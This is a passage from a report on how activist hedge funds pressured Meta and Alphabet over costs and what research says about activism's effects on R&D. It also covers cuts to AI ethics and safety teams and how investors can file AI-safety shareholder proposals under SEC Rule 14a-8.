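Meta's free cash flow passed Gerstner's $40 billion target mainly because advertising recovered. Meta reported that total costs, including the cost of running its data centers, rose 1% in 2023, while revenue grew about 16%. Without that growth, the company would have fallen well short of the target even with the layoffs.

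Alphabet conceded less. Its workforce stayed well above TCI's 150,000: it was about 182,500 at the end of 2023 and had returned to roughly 190,000 by the end of 2025. Buybacks rose slightly, from $59.3 billion in 2022 to $61.5 billion in 2023.

### Whether the letters caused the cuts

The timing strongly suggests that the letter did not prompt Meta's first round of layoffs. On September 21, more than a month before the letter, a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Fox Business as *Meta and Google are cutting staff. Just don’t mention layoffs*, described plans to cut Meta's costs by at least 10% within a few months, largely by reducing employment. Eight days later, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta would be "somewhat smaller" by the end of 2023, according to *Meta tells employees it will freeze hiring and restructure some teams* (Wagner, 2022). On the day of the letter, Fortune (2022)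 noted reports that Meta was already considering layoffs of up to 15%.

Meta's own statement is stronger evidence than the press reports. In its *Form 8-K* (2022), a notice to the SEC of important news, Meta stated on November 9 that its October 26 spending forecasts already accounted for the layoff of 11,000 people. Gerstner's letter could have caused the layoff only if it changed the plans of a company with 87,000 employees in the two days before those forecasts. He was recommending something that Meta's management had already largely decided to do.

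The second round is harder to explain, because Meta's plans did change after October. The shares fell 24% the day after the October results, when investors saw how much the company still planned to spend. Within two weeks Meta had lowered the midpoint of its expense forecast by $1.5 billion, and Zuckerberg had promised staff a leaner cost structure than the one he had recently outlined to investors. In February he announced the "year of efficiency", and the shares rose by more than a fifth in a day. Carpenter (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg and Wall Street are finally meeting in the middle*, quoted the analyst Brent Thill, who concluded that Zuckerberg was "clearly listening to Wall Street". Thill was probably right about the later cuts. But by then investors across the market were pressing Zuckerberg to spend less, and a fund with 0.1% of the shares was a small part of that pressure.

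A falling share price can put pressure on a founder whom nobody can dismiss. Meta pays its employees largely in shares. Granting $12 billion of stock, about what Meta's share-based pay cost it in 2022, takes 36 million shares at the price of December 2021 and 96 million at $125. At the lower price, the company must either dilute its existing shareholders more or offer its engineers less than competitors do. Carpenter (2022), in *Meta is reportedly preparing mass layoffs. Why anti-metaverse investors might be disappointed*, made the same point about recruitment but correctly expected Zuckerberg to protect the metaverse anyway, because of his voting majority.

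Higher interest rates probably influenced both the funds and the companies. The US central bank raised its main rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 4% by December. At an interest rate of 1%, a profit of $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $91 today; at 5% it is worth $61. Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%* quotes Gerstner making this argument when he wrote that "the cost of capital has radically changed". If higher rates led investors to write letters and executives to cut costs, the cuts would have followed the letters even if the letters had no influence. But rates alone do not explain Meta's choices. They should have hurt the metaverse most, since Meta expected it to take a decade to pay off, yet it was the one large project whose losses Zuckerberg allowed to grow.

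Other technology companies cut jobs in the same months. Microsoft and Amazon did so without a comparable public campaign.

| Company | Workforce growth, 2019–2022 | Job cuts announced, November 2022–March 2023 | Public letter asking for cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 92% | 21,000 | Altimeter |
| Alphabet | 60% | 12,000 | TCI |
| Amazon | 93% | 27,000 | None |
| Microsoft | 53% | 10,000 | None |
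| Apple | 20% | No mass layoff | None |

Apple had hired the least during the pandemic, and it was the only one of the five to avoid a mass layoff. This fits Zuckerberg's explanation that companies had hired for a boom that ended. Meta made by far the deepest cuts relative to its size, but it was also the only one of the five whose annual revenue fell. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of falling revenue from any effect of the letter.

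TCI has a somewhat better claim to influence than Altimeter. Alphabet's layoffs came two months after TCI's first letter, and no filing shows that the company had decided on them before the letter. In October it had only planned to hire fewer people, according to The Irish Times' *Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive head count and costs* (2022). Fortune (2023) described the layoffs as following investor pressure to curb spending. Alphabet's shares also rose by nearly 3% on the day of TCI's letter, about twice as much as the Nasdaq index, whereas Meta's barely moved on the day of Altimeter's. However, Microsoft had announced its own cuts two days before Alphabet, and Amazon two weeks before, so Pichai could have been following their example rather than Hohn's advice.

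The companies hold better evidence. Board minutes would show when Meta's directors first discussed a second round of cuts and whether anyone mentioned Altimeter. A draft of Alphabet's layoff plan from before November 15 would rule out TCI as the cause, while a December draft that used the letter's figures would support TCI's claim. On the public record, Altimeter's letter had little or no effect on Meta's first layoffs. Both funds may have made the later cuts somewhat easier to justify.

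### Ethics, trust and safety teams

Neither fund's main demands singled out staff who worked on AI risks or harmful content. A target for total headcount lets managers choose which jobs to cut, and they have good reason to protect teams that bring in revenue. In 2022 and 2023, several of the largest AI developers reduced or broke up teams that worked on AI risks or harmful content.

| Company and team | What happened | Reason given |
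|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Meta disbanded the team of about two dozen in September 2022 | Product teams would take over the work |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | Twitter dismissed all but one member in November 2022 | Company-wide losses |
| Alphabet, Jigsaw (misinformation and online extremism) | Alphabet dismissed about a third of the staff in early 2023 | Company-wide job cuts |
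| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Microsoft dismissed the remaining members, about seven, in March 2023 | Company-wide job cuts |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Meta split up the team in November 2023 and moved most members to generative AI | Closer contact with product development |

Companies cited cost mainly when the dismissals were part of a wider layoff. Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, defended cutting about half of its workforce by saying that the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Its trust and safety department, which handles abuse and illegal content, initially lost about 15% of its staff. Twitter, by then renamed X, later told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety staff had fallen by 30% worldwide between October 2022 and May 2023.

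At Microsoft, competition seems to have mattered at least as much as cost. The Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven. The technology newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting about that reorganization, in which Microsoft vice president John Montgomery told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had expanded its responsible AI work overall, but the people it dismissed were those who worked directly with the designers.

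The letters cannot explain most of these cases. Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation a month before Gerstner wrote. Twitter was no longer publicly traded when it made its cuts, so public shareholders had no say in them. Neither Altimeter nor TCI had written to Microsoft. In the remaining two cases, Jigsaw and the later reorganization at Meta, investors could at most have strengthened a general drive for efficiency.

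Such a drive can still weaken safety work unintentionally. In his March 2023 memo, Zuckerberg complained that every layer of management adds "latency and risk aversion", and he announced that Meta would remove several layers. He also wanted a higher proportion of engineers, although he promised that Meta would keep meeting its critical and legal obligations. People who review products for possible harm slow releases and are often not engineers, so under these principles their jobs look like overhead unless a law requires them.

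However, the number of staff in a team with "ethics" or "responsible" in its name is a poor measure of safety. Meta argued that people who work alongside product developers have more influence than a separate group. This may well be true of a reviewer who can delay a release, but a specialist who reports to the manager responsible for the launch date is in a weaker position. The companies published too little about these teams' powers for outsiders to tell which arrangement was more common.

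### Spending on AI after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, five weeks after Altimeter's letter. Meta and Alphabet continued to hold down spending for about a year, then both began building data centers on a scale that neither fund had considered.

| Year | Alphabet's capital expenditure | Alphabet's share buybacks | Meta's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | $59.3 billion | $32.0 billion |
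| 2023 | $32.3 billion | $61.5 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | $62.2 billion | $39.2 billion |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | about $46 billion | $72.2 billion |

In 2022 Alphabet spent almost twice as much on share buybacks as on capital expenditure. By 2025 the proportions had reversed. Early in 2026 Alphabet forecast capital expenditure of $175–185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115–135 billion. Even the bottom of Meta's range was more than four times the $25 billion a year Gerstner had recommended.

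Accounting rules delay much of this spending's effect on reported profits. If a company buys $90 billion of servers and expects to use them for six years, it pays the cash upfront but records an expense of only $15 billion a year. Free cash flow therefore falls well before profit does. Shareholders who mainly watch profits may be slow to object, and by the time the expense has built up, the company has already bought the equipment.

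Meta went on cutting jobs in 2026, reducing Reality Labs, its metaverse division, by 10–15% in January, cutting about 700 positions elsewhere in March and laying off many more people in May. International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Orders Surviving Meta Staff to Have Fun* reported that the chief financial officer, Susan Li, had told investors a leaner company would help offset its investment in AI infrastructure. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, put the May cuts at about 10% of staff and noted that Meta was then reporting record revenue and profits. Altimeter had wanted savings on staff to become free cash flow, which a company can return to its shareholders, but Meta was now using them to help pay for data centers. Reality Labs did eventually shrink, but more than three years after Gerstner's letter, when Zuckerberg had turned his attention to AI.

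Waymo's later history complicates the case for TCI's advice. The losses of Other Bets fell from $6.1 billion in 2022 to $4.1 billion in 2023, and Waymo dismissed more than 200 people early in 2023. It then expanded its driverless taxi service to several more US cities, and in February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. If Alphabet had closed Waymo in 2022, its shareholders would have lost most of that value, but Hohn had asked for much smaller losses, not for Alphabet to close Waymo. Waymo also cut costs before it grew, so its success is compatible with the view that it had been spending too much. The valuation does not show that Waymo is profitable.

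Investors have judged AI spending mostly by whether revenue keeps up with it. Meta's shares fell about 11% in a day in April 2024 and again in October 2025, each time after the company told investors to expect higher spending. In January 2026 Meta forecast its largest spending increase yet, but its shares rose about 10% because the company also expected revenue to grow much faster than analysts had predicted.

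The sell-off in AI shares in autumn 2026 gave critics of AI spending a better chance to challenge it, since falling prices had also preceded both letters in 2022. But a new letter would have to contend with many prominent investors, including Ackman, who are convinced that AI will be profitable. Gerstner's letter did not face this obstacle, because the most unpopular spending in 2022 went to the metaverse, which few investors believed in. Some investors also profit from AI spending. Altimeter owns Nvidia shares, so a cut in AI budgets that helped one of its holdings could hurt another.

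## What activist funds do to research spending and innovation

Meta and Alphabet are only two cases, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the letters they received. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds of companies targeted by activist funds with similar companies that were not. Most find that targets invest less after a campaign. Patent applications hold steady or rise, but targets publish fewer scientific papers. Researchers still dispute whether shareholders gain in the long run, largely because they disagree about which companies make a fair comparison.

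### Lower research spending and more patents

Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, studied 553 US companies that hedge funds targeted between 1994 and 2007. All had applied for a patent and reported spending on research and development (R&D) before the campaign. The researchers paired each target with an untargeted company from the same industry and year that had similar size, market valuation, profitability and recent change in profitability.

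They then measured how each group changed between the five years before the campaign and the five years after it. The estimated effect of a campaign is

(targets after − targets before) − (comparison companies after − comparison companies before).

If patents rose by 20% at the targets and by 5% at the comparison companies, the estimate would be about 15%. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as a recession.

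| Measure | Change at targets relative to comparison companies |
|---|---|
| R&D spending | –$11 million a year, about 20% of the sample average |
| R&D spending as a share of assets | No significant change |
| Patent applications that later succeeded | +15% |
| Citations per patent | +15.5% |
| Inventors leaving | +6% |
| Inventors hired | +9% |

Researchers use citations, which are references in later patents, as a rough measure of an invention's influence. R&D spending at the targeted companies fell roughly in line with their size, because they also sold divisions and bought less equipment.

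Brav and colleagues attribute the higher output from a smaller budget to a narrower focus. Patents rose mainly at companies whose inventions had spanned many technologies. The increase came in the field where each company already held the most patents, with no clear change in the fields where it held the fewest. Targets also sold patents more often, especially patents far from their main business. Citations to the sold patents had been declining but recovered under the new owners, which suggests the buyers had more use for them. Inventors who stayed at a target produced about one more patent over three years than their counterparts at comparison companies, and those who left also tended to do better at their new employers.

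These gains are small in absolute terms. The average target had applied for only 1.27 patents in the year before the campaign, and at least half had applied for none. A 15% increase from that average is about 0.2 more applications a year.

A fund might also be good at picking companies that are about to improve. *Hedge Funds and Corporate Innovation*, which uses data from 1998 to 2006, reports more and better patents at companies with more hedge fund ownership of any kind. To separate picking from intervening, Brav and colleagues looked at 79 cases in which a fund held more than 5% of a company as a passive investor and then declared that it wanted to influence management. Patent applications rose by about 12% relative to companies where the fund stayed passive. Funds owned shares in both groups, so their choice of companies alone can't explain the difference. But funds also choose when to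 stop being passive, and may do so when they see that a company is ready to change. The researchers found similar gains in hostile campaigns. Managers resisted the fund in those cases, so they are less likely to have planned the same changes anyway.

### Fewer scientific papers

Patents cover inventions that a company hopes to use or sell, so they are a poor measure of basic research, whose results often help competitors as much as the company that paid for it. Companies do not disclose what they spend on basic research, so Elia Ferracuti, Kevin Standridge and Rahul Vashishtha counted companies' articles in academic journals. They summarized the results in *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In the five years after an activist campaign, the number of articles published by targeted companies fell by 14–20% relative to similar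 companies, and the drop was especially large in the most influential journals.

*How Hedge Fund Activism Leads Companies Away From Basic Research*, an account from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where two of the study's three researchers teach, reports a 20–30% decline in basic research. The study covered 639 campaigns at 487 companies over two decades. Patent filings stayed roughly level, so the companies had not given up on innovation in general.

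Fewer articles could also mean that companies continued their research but kept it secret. The researchers tested this by studying drug companies, whose candidate drugs they could compare with existing ones by chemical structure. After a campaign, the companies pursued 31% fewer novel compounds and 133% more "me-too" drugs, which are chemically close to existing medicines. Their total drug development activity did not change, and secrecy alone would not explain the shift away from novel compounds.

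The researchers' main example is DuPont, the chemical company that invented nylon and Kevlar. In 2014 Trian, the fund that later lost its contest at Disney, criticized DuPont for spending too much on research with too little return. Trian spent about $8 million on a proxy contest and lost the vote in May 2015, but the chief executive left that autumn and DuPont cut research substantially. In Fuqua School of Business' *Can Shareholder Pressure Undermine Breakthrough Science?*, Ferracuti recounted a DuPont chemist's description of how scientists who had been free to study questions with no immediate use now had to work on problems with a clear profit objective.

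Ferracuti also reported that rivals of a target published less, probably because their managers feared being targeted too. If so, a few campaigns can reduce research across an industry. Ferracuti conceded that it is very difficult to rule out that funds cut only wasteful projects. The drop in articles in leading journals and the turn away from novel drugs make that explanation less likely, although a prestigious article can still be a poor investment for the company.

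### Why the comparison companies matter

Activist funds often target a company after its results have worsened. Some of these companies would have recovered anyway, because a bad year passed or because managers were already responding. A researcher who credits the fund with the whole recovery will overstate the effect of activism.

Suppose that a group of targets had a return on assets (profit as a percentage of the value of what a company owns) of 10% three years before the campaign. It fell to 4% by the year of the campaign and recovered to 7% three years later. A researcher could compare these invented targets with either of two groups of untargeted companies:

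| Group | Three years before | Campaign year | Three years after | Change after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10% | 4% | 7% | +3 points |
| Untargeted companies with steady profitability | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Untargeted companies with the same earlier decline | 10% | 4% | 8% | +4 points |

Both comparison groups match the targets exactly in the year of the campaign. Activism appears to raise profitability by 3 points relative to the steady companies, but to lower it by 1 point relative to the companies that had suffered the same decline.

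deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-term economic consequences of hedge fund activist interventions*, met this problem in real data on 1,964 campaigns from 1994 to 2011. When they chose comparison companies with a similar size, industry and level of profitability, the targets seemed to improve. When they also matched the recent trend in profitability, the improvement disappeared.

*The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Baker, 2021) compares this pattern to one that labor economists know from job training programs. People tend to enroll after their earnings have dropped, so part of the later rise might have happened without the training. Baker applied the methods of four earlier papers to one large set of campaigns from 1994 to 2016 and obtained widely differing estimates. Baker then weighted each untargeted company by how closely it resembled the companies that funds usually choose,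 based on characteristics such as past returns, dividends and analyst coverage. With these weights, campaigns had no clear effect on profitability over the next five years.

This criticism applies less strongly to the patent results. Brav and colleagues matched companies on their recent change in profitability, and patenting at targets and comparison companies had moved in parallel for three years before the campaigns. Still, researchers can only match companies on what they can observe. A fund that talks to former employees may know that a promising product is about to appear, and the estimate would then overstate the fund's effect. It would understate that effect if the fund instead knew that managers would never change without outside pressure.

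### Long-term value and investment

Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang defended activism in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015). They followed targets for five years and found no evidence that early gains came at the expense of later performance, either overall or in hostile campaigns and campaigns that pressed a company to invest less. Brav and Jiang also worked on the patent study, so two of the main papers in favor of activism share two authors.

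Martijn Cremers, Erasmo Giambona and two colleagues replied in *Hedge Fund Activism And Long-Term Firm Value* (2015) that the positive results probably reflected the funds' habit of choosing poorly performing companies. In *Activist Hedge Funds and the Corporation*, Cremers, Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe found that similar companies without an activist did better in the long term. Opponents of activism quickly took up this work. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm with a commercial interest in defending boards against activists, said in a memo also titled *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value* (2015) that the first paper showed activism "more likely destroys long-term value". Baker's more cautious summary is that the earlier positive findings disappear after better matching.

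The result also depends on whether researchers weight companies equally or by size. Suppose one target worth $22 million gains 50% and another worth $22 billion loses 1%. The average gain per company is 24.5%, but shareholders together lose $209 million. deHaan and colleagues found that the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average, produced most of the long-term gains in earlier studies. The larger 80% gained at first, but after two years their returns did not differ reliably from those of comparable shares. When the researchers weighted companies by size, the long-term effect on shareholders was indistinguishable from zero, and they found no evidence of harm.

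Much of the remaining gain came from takeovers. Other companies bought 19% of the targets in this sample, and those targets returned 26.4% more than comparable shares over two years when weighted by size. Targets that stayed listed for at least two years showed no reliable gain. A fund is unlikely to profit this way from an AI developer worth more than a trillion dollars, because almost no buyer could afford the company and antitrust authorities would probably object to those that could.

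DesJardine and Durand's *Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism on firm financial and social performance* (2020) reached a more negative conclusion from 1,324 campaigns between 2000 and 2016. The value of targets rose at first, but was 4.9% below its pre-campaign level in the fourth year and 9.7% below it in the fifth. According to HEC Paris, the French business school where Durand teaches, the average target lost 7% of its employees within five years. Its R&D spending fell by 9%, somewhat more than the 6.6% fall in its operating expenses.

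Baker's results partly support this account. Targets did better than comparable companies for three years and worse in the next two, but the difference over the full five years was not statistically significant. Employment fell immediately. Annual investment, which here includes both R&D and capital expenditure, fell by about 0.4% of assets, compared with a typical level of 5.8% before the campaigns. Payouts to shareholders rose by about the same amount. The fall in investment is borderline statistically significant. Investment rose after the earliest campaigns in the sample and fell after those since 2000.

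Other researchers disagree about the size of the cut. Law professor John Coffee and finance professor Darius Palia reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded, as Baker reports, that campaigns seemed to substantially reduce long-term investment, both at targets and at companies that funds had not targeted. deHaan and colleagues found little consistent change in R&D, advertising or equipment spending. Both Baker and deHaan's team used campaign data that Brav had shared, so their disagreement with Brav's more favorable results comes mainly from their methods. A modest reduction in investment fits most of this evidence better than a collapse in research or no effect.

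### Companies with strong social records

Social and environmental programs often take years to produce a financial return, which makes them easy to cut or postpone. DesJardine and Durand interviewed the chief executive of a large multinational who had responded to an activist campaign by telling managers to spend the next nine months working only on things that directly affected short-term profits. In their data, the social performance of targeted companies stagnated. HEC Paris puts the gap between targets and similar companies at 25% after five years. That gap could have opened because the other companies kept improving, so it doesn't show that targets cut their programs by a quarter.

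DesJardine and Durand later studied the opposite question with Emilio Marti, whether a company's social record affects its chance of becoming a target. They used US campaigns from 2000 to 2016 and found that activist funds were significantly more likely to target companies with strong records, FAnews reported. In a summary, ARCS, a network of researchers on corporate sustainability, attributes this to the funds' belief that spending on social goals is wasteful. A fund may therefore see a public commitment to social goals as a sign that a company has costs to cut and managers who are willing to give up profit. Alternatively, companies with strong social records may tend to have comfortable cash reserves, which attract activists for ordinary financial reasons.

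If the pattern extends to AI, a listed developer that advertises its safety spending could draw the attention of funds that want to cut it. Anthropic, which has written a public purpose into its legal form, can hardly hide its safety spending. It could present the spending as protection against lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention, which even a purely financial investor has reason to value. That argument works well for testing a model before release but less well for research on risks from systems that do not yet exist. A company that justifies all its safety work on commercial grounds may find such research harder to defend later.

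Vashishtha recommends explaining the value of long-term research to shareholders before an activist fund appears, and making sure the board is committed to that research. For safety research, this is risky because the explanation may also help a fund find the budget. The risk is probably worth taking at a company that needs other shareholders' votes to defeat a fund. It matters less where founders hold a majority of the votes.

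### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Half of the targets in the patent study had a market value of $222 million or less. Anthropic's offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, more than 6,000 times as much. The funds in the study also held much bigger stakes than any fund is likely to hold in a company that large. Brav and colleagues counted campaigns by investors with more than 5% of the shares, or at least 2% at companies worth over $1 billion. Altimeter's 0.1% stake in Meta and TCI's stake of roughly 0.5% in Alphabet would have been too small to qualify. Baker shows that the typical size of targets has grown since the 1990s, but even the later samples contain few companies comparable to the largest AI developers.

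Patents are also a poor measure of safety research. A new way to detect whether a model is deceiving its users may never bring in revenue, and its inventors may want competitors to use it. Safety research resembles the basic science that Ferracuti and colleagues studied because its benefits arrive late, are uncertain and go partly to other companies. Their finding is therefore more relevant to AI safety than the increase in patents. However, an AI developer might stop publishing to protect its lead while its safety research continues. Outsiders cannot check whether the research has continued by examining the company's products as easily as they can compare the chemical structures of drugs.

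The narrower focus that raised patent output could help or hurt safety work. Customers who let an AI agent handle their accounts will pay for reliability, so a fund may accept that testing belongs to the core business. Research on the long-term behavior of more powerful systems looks more like the patents that targets sold because they were far from the core business. A company cannot sell a safety team as easily as a patent, but some of its researchers may leave for universities or competitors. The inventors in the patent study did well after such moves. A safety researcher may also do good work elsewhere, but can no longer check the former employer's unreleased models for faults.

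In the Fuqua School of Business interview, Ferracuti argued that private companies such as OpenAI spend heavily on product development and data centers, while a few large listed companies, such as Google, Microsoft and IBM, do most of the underlying research. If so, shareholder pressure on those few companies would affect much of the field. Ferracuti underestimated the research at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which was also private at the time. But Anthropic has since listed, so more of the field's research is now exposed to pressure from public shareholders. Activist campaigns may affect rivals less in AI than in other industries, because a founder with a majority of the votes has little reason to fear being the next target.

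The closest evidence on safety concerns workplace injuries. Using US data, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that injury and illness rates were higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts than at those that had missed or comfortably beaten them. Employees at the companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts had heavier workloads, and those companies had made unusual cuts to spending that managers could easily postpone. An AI developer slightly short of its forecast could be similarly tempted to shorten a round of testing.

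Caskey and Ozel studied the pressure of quarterly forecasts, which every large listed company faces with or without an activist. Nobody has yet shown that campaigns by activist funds raise injury rates. Baker notes that the government's surveys of workplace injuries are confidential, which makes such a study difficult. A similar study of AI developers would be even harder, because they do not report failures in a standard form that would let researchers compare companies.

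## Getting an AI proposal onto the ballot

Few investors who want an AI developer to test its models more carefully could afford a campaign like Elliott's at Salesforce, but a shareholder proposal costs far less. Under Rule 14a-8, a US securities rule first adopted in 1942, a company must print a qualifying proposal in its own proxy statement, which goes to every voter. The rule was still in force in early December 2026, but SEC staff had stopped settling disputes over which proposals qualify, and the SEC had proposed to rescind the rule.

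### Who may file, and when

A filer must have held voting shares continuously for a minimum period, which is shorter for larger holdings. The SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the official text of the rule, gives three alternatives:

| Value of voting shares | Minimum holding period |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | Three years |
| $15,000 | Two years |
| $25,000 | One year |

Shareholders may not combine their holdings to reach a threshold, and non-voting shares, such as one of Alphabet's three classes, do not count. According to the SEC's *Shareholder Proposals Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M (CF)* (2025), the filer values the shares at their highest price in the 60 days before filing, so a brief fall in the share price does not disqualify the filer.

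The holding period delays proposals at newly listed companies. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, an investor needed 302 shares to hold $25,000 worth. Someone who bought them on the first day of trading could file from November 2027, in time for the 2028 annual meeting. A small investor with 25 shares, worth $2,075 at that price, would have to wait until November 2029 unless the price rose enough for the holding to qualify for a shorter holding period.

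Each person may file one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including the supporting statement. The filer must promise to keep the shares until the meeting and offer times to discuss the proposal with the company. The filer or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If both fail to appear without good reason, the company may refuse that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

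A proposal for a regular annual meeting must arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet dated its 2026 statement April 24. If it keeps to that date in 2027, a proposal that arrives on the last possible day would follow this timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2026 | Alphabet receives the proposal |
| January 8, 2027 | Last day for Alphabet to point out a procedural defect |
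| January 22 | Last day for the filer to correct a defect reported on January 8 |
| February 3 | Last day for Alphabet to tell the SEC and the filer that it intends to leave the proposal out |
| March 25 | Last day for Alphabet to show the filer its statement opposing the proposal |
| April 24 | Alphabet publishes its proxy statement |

### Grounds for leaving a proposal out

A company may exclude a proposal that meets all these requirements if it can show that one of 13 further grounds applies. Some are narrow, such as personal grievances and requests for a dividend of a specific size. Seven are more likely to affect proposals about AI:

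| Ground | AI proposal at risk |
|---|---|
| Improper under state law | A binding instruction to the board to stop training a model |
| Relevance | A request about a product that makes up less than 5% of assets, earnings and sales and has no other significance for the company |
| Ordinary business | A request to rehire a dismissed safety team |
| Director elections | A request to remove a director before the end of the term |
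| Substantially implemented | A request for a safety policy where the company already has one |
| Duplication | A request for a report on training data, filed after another investor's |
| Resubmission | A request on a subject that recently won too few votes |

Most proposals are precatory, or worded as recommendations, because of the state-law ground. Under many states' laws, shareholders cannot order the board to make a business decision, but the SEC assumes that a recommendation is proper unless the company shows otherwise. Under the duplication ground, if two groups ask for nearly the same report, the company can leave out the later request, even if the groups have opposite political aims.

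Most arguments concern ordinary business, meaning daily decisions that shareholders cannot practically make at a yearly meeting, such as hiring and dismissing employees. A proposal about such a matter can still qualify if it focuses on a policy issue important enough to go beyond daily management. In the February 2025 bulletin, SEC staff said they would judge that importance for the individual company, instead of asking only whether the issue mattered to society. This probably helps investors at companies that build frontier models, where AI risk is a large part of the business, but it makes the same request easier to exclude at a retailer that only uses a chatbot to answer customers.

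Companies can also argue that a proposal micromanages them, meaning that even if its subject is acceptable, the request is too detailed or dictates a method or a deadline for a complex policy. The SEC bulletin cites two decisions from March 2019 about climate proposals. Staff let the oil company Devon Energy exclude a request for yearly reports on short-, medium- and long-term emission targets aligned with the Paris Agreement. They did not let Anadarko Petroleum exclude a request for a report on "if, and how" it planned to reduce its contribution to climate change in line with the same agreement. In the staff's view, Devon would in effect have had to adopt targets with deadlines, while Anadarko could decide what to do.

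A company can exclude a proposal that micromanages it even if the proposal is precatory (non-binding) or asks for a report instead of an action. Since 1983 the SEC has looked at the subject of the report, so a request for a report on an ordinary business matter is as open to exclusion as a request to change that matter.

### Redrafting an AI request

Suppose an investor wants a frontier AI developer to test its models more thoroughly and writes:

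> Shareholders request that the company delay each new model for 90 days of testing by an outside laboratory, spend 20% of its research budget on safety, and publish all test results every quarter.

The company would have a strong micromanagement argument. The 90 days, the outside laboratory, the budget share and the quarterly schedule each replace a decision that managers would otherwise make. A version closer to the Anadarko request would read:

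> Shareholders request that the board publish a report, at reasonable cost and without confidential information, on whether and how the company plans to assess severe risks from its most capable models before release, including the benefits and drawbacks of testing by outside experts.

The new version keeps the subject but leaves the method, timing and budget to the board. The supporting statement must also change, because SEC staff read a proposal as a whole. If the 90-day delay reappeared there as the real aim, the company could still object. The investor should use the statement to show why the issue matters at this company, for example by citing its spending on AI or a failure it has disclosed. Naming what the company's existing safety reports leave out also helps, since the company may otherwise argue that it has already done what the proposal asks.

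The redraft is much weaker because it replaces the request for a delay, which might prevent harm, with a request for an explanation. Even if shareholders passed it and the board complied, the board could publish a report concluding that its current testing is sufficient.

An investor could also ask the board to consider safety results when it sets senior executives' bonuses, because proposals about their pay generally do not count as ordinary business. But pay must be the proposal's real subject. In 2012 SEC staff let Delta Air Lines exclude a proposal that would have withheld executives' incentive pay until the company funded certain retirement accounts, because the proposal was actually about employee benefits.

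Investors have mostly drafted AI proposals well enough to get them onto the ballot. Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The 2026 Proxy Season* that about 90% of those filed since 2024 reached a vote. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, got one to a vote at both Alphabet and Meta. The proposal asked the companies to assess the risks of improperly using outside data to develop AI, but did not tell them which data to use.

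### Votes needed to file again

A company may exclude a proposal if investors last voted on substantially the same subject within the past three calendar years and support in that vote was too low. The minimum is 5% of the votes cast if the subject came to a vote once in the past five calendar years, 15% if it did so twice, and 25% if it did so three or more times. Because of the three-year limit, a rejected subject can eventually return.

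The rule does not adjust for founder control. If founders vote against a proposal, it needs much stronger support from the other shareholders to remain eligible for the ballot. The table uses the founders' voting power in 2026 and assumes that every shareholder votes.

| Earlier votes on the subject | Minimum share of all votes | Share of non-founder votes needed at Alphabet | Share of non-founder votes needed at Meta |
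|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Two | 15% | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| Three or more | 25% | 53.1% | 63.8% |

After three votes, a subject can therefore win most non-founder votes at Meta and still fall below the minimum for resubmission. The rule already affects the proposal on AI data. Glass Lewis recorded 12.3% support at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta in 2026, when shareholders at each company voted on it for the second year in a row. Both companies could now exclude a new version, although neither tries to exclude many proposals.

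### How SEC staff stopped deciding disputes

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal asked SEC staff for a no-action letter saying they did not object. The shareholder who filed the proposal could reply in writing without hiring a lawyer. The staff's letters did not bind the courts, but companies and investors generally followed them. Companies sent more than 378 such requests in the 2025 season, according to *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (Ising, Mueller and colleagues, 2026).

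On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season that ran until September 2026. The SEC (2025) cited the backlog after a long government shutdown and the large amount of guidance already available. Companies that planned to exclude a proposal still had to give notice at least 80 days before filing their proxy statements. If a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, staff would send a letter of no objection without checking the claim.

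The staff made one exception and would still consider arguments that a proposal was improper under state law. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins had suggested that companies might be able to exclude precatory (non-binding) proposals on this ground. If the staff had agreed, companies could have excluded nearly every AI proposal, regardless of its wording. No company asked the staff to decide this that season.

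Investors submitted about 789 proposals in the 2026 season, 17% fewer than the 951 submitted a year earlier. The new policy may have discouraged some submissions, but other causes predate it. Zepralka and colleagues report that environmental proposals had fallen from 182 to 138 the year before, and attribute the continuing decline partly to political pressure. AI proposals rose slightly, from 18 to 20.

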